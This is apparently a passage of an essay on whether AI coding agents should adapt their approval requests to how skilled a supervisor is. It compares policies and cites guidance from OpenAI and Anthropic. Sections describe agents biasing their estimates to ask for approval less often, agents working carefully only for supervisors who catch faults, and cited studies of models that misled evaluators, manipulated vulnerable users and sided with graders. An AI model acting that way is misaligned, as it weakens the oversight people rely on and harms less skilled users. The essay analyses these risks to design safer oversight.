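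In a 2025 meta-analysis, Tetzlaff and colleagues combined 60 such studies, with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, people with little prior knowledge learned more with strong support, by 0.505 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner with strong support would outscore about 69% of beginners with weak support. Knowledgeable people learned more with weak support, by 0.428 standard deviations. The eLearning Coach reports that the effect held across many settings, though its size varied with the subject and the level of education.

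These studies measured learning rather than supervision. Checking the notes against one's own interpretation distracts a reader who is trying to understand a play, but comparing an agent's explanation with what one already knows is a large part of supervision. Explanations may therefore harm expert supervisors less. Kalyuga also notes that the effect often doesn't fully reverse, so some help for novices leaves experts no worse off.

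Studies of practical tasks have had mixed results. *Visual Cue Interactions in AR-Guided Needle Insertion* (2026) tested visual cues in a simulated biopsy. Guidance on the needle's path made novices more accurate and had no comparable benefit for experts. But another cue, a display window, cut experts' time by about 12% and roughly halved how often they had to pull back, so experts may sometimes need different help rather than less help. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people working with an AI agent averaged a score of 125 without explanations and 114 with them. The groups were small (14 and 24), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

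### How an agent could misjudge a supervisor

Skill is specific to a task. Kalyuga uses "expertise" so narrowly that a preschool child can be an expert at a type of paper folding. A single skill rating for each developer would therefore be wrong for many of the requests an agent sends that developer.

An agent could rate people separately for each kind of request, but it would need a lot of evidence. If a test with 20 planted faults takes about 17 working days, running one for each of four kinds of request would take about 67, and by then the team may have switched to a different agent.

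Even a fairly accurate estimate of skill can mislead an agent if experts are scarce. Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 developers can reliably judge database commands, and that the agent correctly classifies 80% of these experts and 80% of everyone else. It will rate 16 of the experts as experts, but also 16 of the other 80 developers, so half of its expert ratings will be wrong.

Anthropic rated expertise partly by how precisely people framed their directions. That can work for comparing large groups, but it is less reliable for judging one person. A precise request may come from a colleague's specification or another AI model, and someone who knows the system well may write short, clumsy requests, perhaps in a second language. An agent could get better evidence by asking the supervisor to predict what a command will change. It shouldn't judge skill by speed. Kalyuga describes skipping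 intermediate steps as a typical sign of expertise, but people who approve requests without reading them also skip those steps.

A long record of approvals is even weaker evidence of skill. When Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig, the system treated an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that a developer wanted fewer check-ins. Claude Code's users approve more than 90% of permission prompts, so a typical user would meet that threshold, as would someone who approves everything without reading it.

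Salerno and colleagues warn that supervisors can also approve requests out of fatigue. An agent that responds by asking less could end up treating approvals from one tiring week as lasting permission. But a tired supervisor stops few bad requests anyway, and fewer prompts might help them recover their attention. That is a good reason to ask less if a sandbox, a backup or another reviewer covers the actions the agent no longer asks about.

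### Worse service and less say

Adapting to skill could also be unfair to less skilled supervisors. An agent might give a novice simplified explanations that leave out a useful option, or let a colleague decide without telling the novice why. This could keep the novice from learning, because they never see the difficult decisions. The novice may also know something the colleague doesn't. For example, an accountant who can't read a database command may be the only person who knows which invoices the law requires the shop to keep.

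Sending every supervisor the same requests can leave novices without a real say. Someone who has to approve a command they don't understand takes on responsibility for it without gaining any control. A fairer design would give novices more help without taking away any of their powers. They could still refuse the action, stop the agent or open the full technical details. If the agent also asked a colleague, the colleague could refuse the action but couldn't overrule the novice's refusal.

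People may also need less help as they learn. Kalyuga describes research by Nückles and colleagues on university students who wrote journals about what they were learning. Prompts helped at first, but by the second half of the semester the students who received them learned no more than the others and put in less effort. Withdrawing the prompts gradually, according to each student's performance, worked better than keeping them. An agent could likewise shorten its explanations as a supervisor gets better at catching planted faults.

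Adapting requests to apparent skill can also take some control away from skilled people. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of respondents refused to give blanket permission and preferred to answer each request. If an agent asked one of these people less often because it rated them an expert, it would be overriding their choice.

### An agent that judges its own supervisor

Every request delays the agent's task, so an agent that decides how much scrutiny it needs could find a reason to ask less, whatever it concludes about the supervisor. It could reason that an expert doesn't need so many questions or that a novice can't answer them usefully. Training that rewards fast completion could be enough to bias its estimates, even if the agent intends no harm.

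The obvious remedy is to let something other than the agent decide when to ask. Hedwig does this in part, because a separate program makes that decision and never passes its scores to the language model. But one of the program's inputs is the model's confidence, so an overconfident model might still get less scrutiny. A rule based only on the action, such as always asking before deleting data on a live server, avoids that problem.

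If training rewards an agent for getting approval, the agent might learn to work carefully only for expert supervisors, provided it can tell them from novices. Suppose that both approve all good work, but a novice catches 10% of faulty work and an expert catches 60%. Doing the job properly then raises the agent's approval rate by 10 percentage points with the novice and 60 with the expert, so the reward for careful work is six times as large with the expert.

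*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports related behaviour in experiments. Models trained with an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when their answers were wrong. When the researchers rewarded only answers that were actually correct, approval of wrong work rose much less, and people who evaluated programs became better calibrated. But on a question-answering task, this reward gave the models no incentive to explain themselves well, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

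In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. A company that looked only at average results could easily miss the manipulation.

Those models are well out of date, but newer ones can also learn to please whoever grades them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

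These experiments give companies good reason not to use a supervisor's approval as the reward, although none of them shows that current coding agents exploit unskilled supervisors. A company could instead reward results that independent tests confirm later, and compare the quality of the agent's work for skilled and unskilled supervisors. If the work is worse for people who catch fewer faults, the company should investigate, although the cause may be that those people also give less precise instructions.

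### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published guidance on when an agent should stop and ask. The guidance mostly bases the decision on the task, the risk and the user's settings rather than the user's skill.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, although OpenAI says its released models don't yet fully follow it. The October 2025 version requires an agent to work within a scope shared with the user. The scope covers which goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must pause. It must also include a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. The agent may not exceed the scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest.

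OpenAI also warns against a scope so narrow that the agent has to confirm trivial actions, because this could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". For actions that are hard to undo, it recommends backups and trial runs. In one of its examples, an agent asked to clear out old email proposes to show the user a list before unsubscribing from anything, and to archive messages instead of deleting them. The request resembles the one that led to Summer Yue losing part of an inbox.

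These rules on scope and side effects don't mention the user's expertise, but they limit how an agent could adapt to it. Both are "root" rules, which neither users nor developers can override. Lower-ranking guidelines, on matters such as style, can give way to context or a user's history, so an agent could reasonably give an experienced developer shorter explanations. It could also agree on a wider scope with that developer, but it couldn't assume one just because the developer seemed competent.

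OpenAI allows some rules to vary with a user's age. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes the principles it added in December 2025 for users aged 13 to 17. Skill is a harder basis for such rules because the same person may be an expert at one task and a novice at another within the same hour.

According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), users can always allow, require approval for, or block each type of action. Claude Code's Plan Mode lets them review and edit the whole plan before Claude starts work. Anthropic also trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. On complex tasks, Claude checks in about twice as often as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often.

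Anthropic presents this as a sign that the training works. But an agent that asks when it is unsure won't ask when it is confidently wrong, and the approach doesn't account for whether the user can answer well. Anthropic's earlier *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* says people should keep control, particularly before high-stakes decisions. That suggests fixed checkpoints for such decisions, whoever is supervising.

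### Five policies compared

A company could treat supervisors' skill in at least five ways. The policies differ most in what happens when the agent's estimate is wrong.

| Policy | If the agent overrates the supervisor | If the agent underrates the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Same requests for everyone | No estimate to get wrong | No estimate to get wrong |
| Adapted explanations, fixed checkpoints | A novice sees too little explanation, but the action still waits | An expert reads a few sentences they didn't need |
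| More checkpoints for novices | A novice gets the usual number | An expert gets needless prompts and may stop reading them |
| Fewer checkpoints for experts | A harmful action may run without anyone seeing it | An expert gets the usual number |
| Referral to a qualified person | A novice decides alone | An expert has to wait for a colleague |

Sending everyone the same requests is simple and treats people equally. It is a reasonable choice for a small team that can't measure skill, especially if every request states the most important consequence in plain language, though novices will still be approving commands they can't judge.

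If the agent adapts only its explanations, every checkpoint stays in place, so misjudging the supervisor's skill does relatively little harm. When the agent is unsure, it should give the fuller explanation, which takes an expert only a few extra seconds and could keep a novice from losing a database. The explanation should be visible without a click, because few people open optional help. However, nobody has shown that adapted explanations help supervisors catch more faults.

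More checkpoints make sense for novices when they can judge the result, for example by trying out each small part of a feature before the agent starts the next. These checkpoints may also help them learn. When novices can't judge the result, more checkpoints may achieve little. Asking someone twice to approve a `TRUNCATE` command won't help if they don't know what it does, and the extra prompts could teach them to click without reading.

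Asking experts less often removes the checks that work best. It can still be worthwhile if experts' agents make fewer bad requests, perhaps because experts give clearer instructions or set tighter limits. Suppose that 0.5% of requests are bad when an expert is in charge and 2% when a novice is. The expert catches 60% of them and the novice 10%. This table shows the average repair time that one check saves:

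| Who checks | If a mistake costs 500 minutes | If a mistake costs 5,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The expert checks their own agent | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| The novice checks their own agent | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| The expert checks the novice's agent | 6 minutes | 60 minutes |

If each check takes 2 minutes, neither the expert nor the novice should check their own agent's requests when mistakes are minor, and both should when mistakes are serious. In this example, whether an agent should ask depends more on how serious a mistake would be than on its supervisor's skill. Skill matters more in deciding whom to ask, because the expert saves six times as much as the novice by checking the same request.

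That makes referral the most valuable policy for serious actions, but only if the agent uses it sparingly. If 20 novices each faced 40 requests a day and the agents referred them all, experts would have 800 referrals to answer. At 3 minutes each, that would take 40 hours a day. Referring only the most serious 2% would reduce this to 16 referrals and 48 minutes. Referrals should go to someone who knows the affected system, and the novice should see the answer and the reason for it. A developer who works alone has nobody to ask, so their agent should use a backup or a practice copy, or leave the action undone.

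The organisation that would bear the loss should decide which actions always need a person's approval and who may give it. For the online shop, that means its managers and whoever maintains the invoice database. Neither the agent nor a developer facing a deadline should be able to remove these approval requirements. The company that sells the agent should supply cautious defaults. Supervisors can choose how much explanation they want.

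Supervisors should be able to see and correct the agent's estimate of their skill at each kind of request, and to see what evidence it used and what changed as a result. Hedwig already lets developers inspect and withdraw the preferences it stores. Many developers would probably welcome such control. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% wanted lasting records of what an agent had done, and 56.1% wanted more detailed control over permissions.

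Supervisors should be able to ask for more help with one click and no justification, but they should need evidence to get fewer checkpoints, such as results on planted faults, because people are often confident even when they have missed faults. A good result should count only for the kind of request tested and expire after a few months or when the team changes agents. The team also needs to record which actions ran without approval because of a supervisor's skill rating, so that a qualified person can check them if the rating turns out to be wrong.
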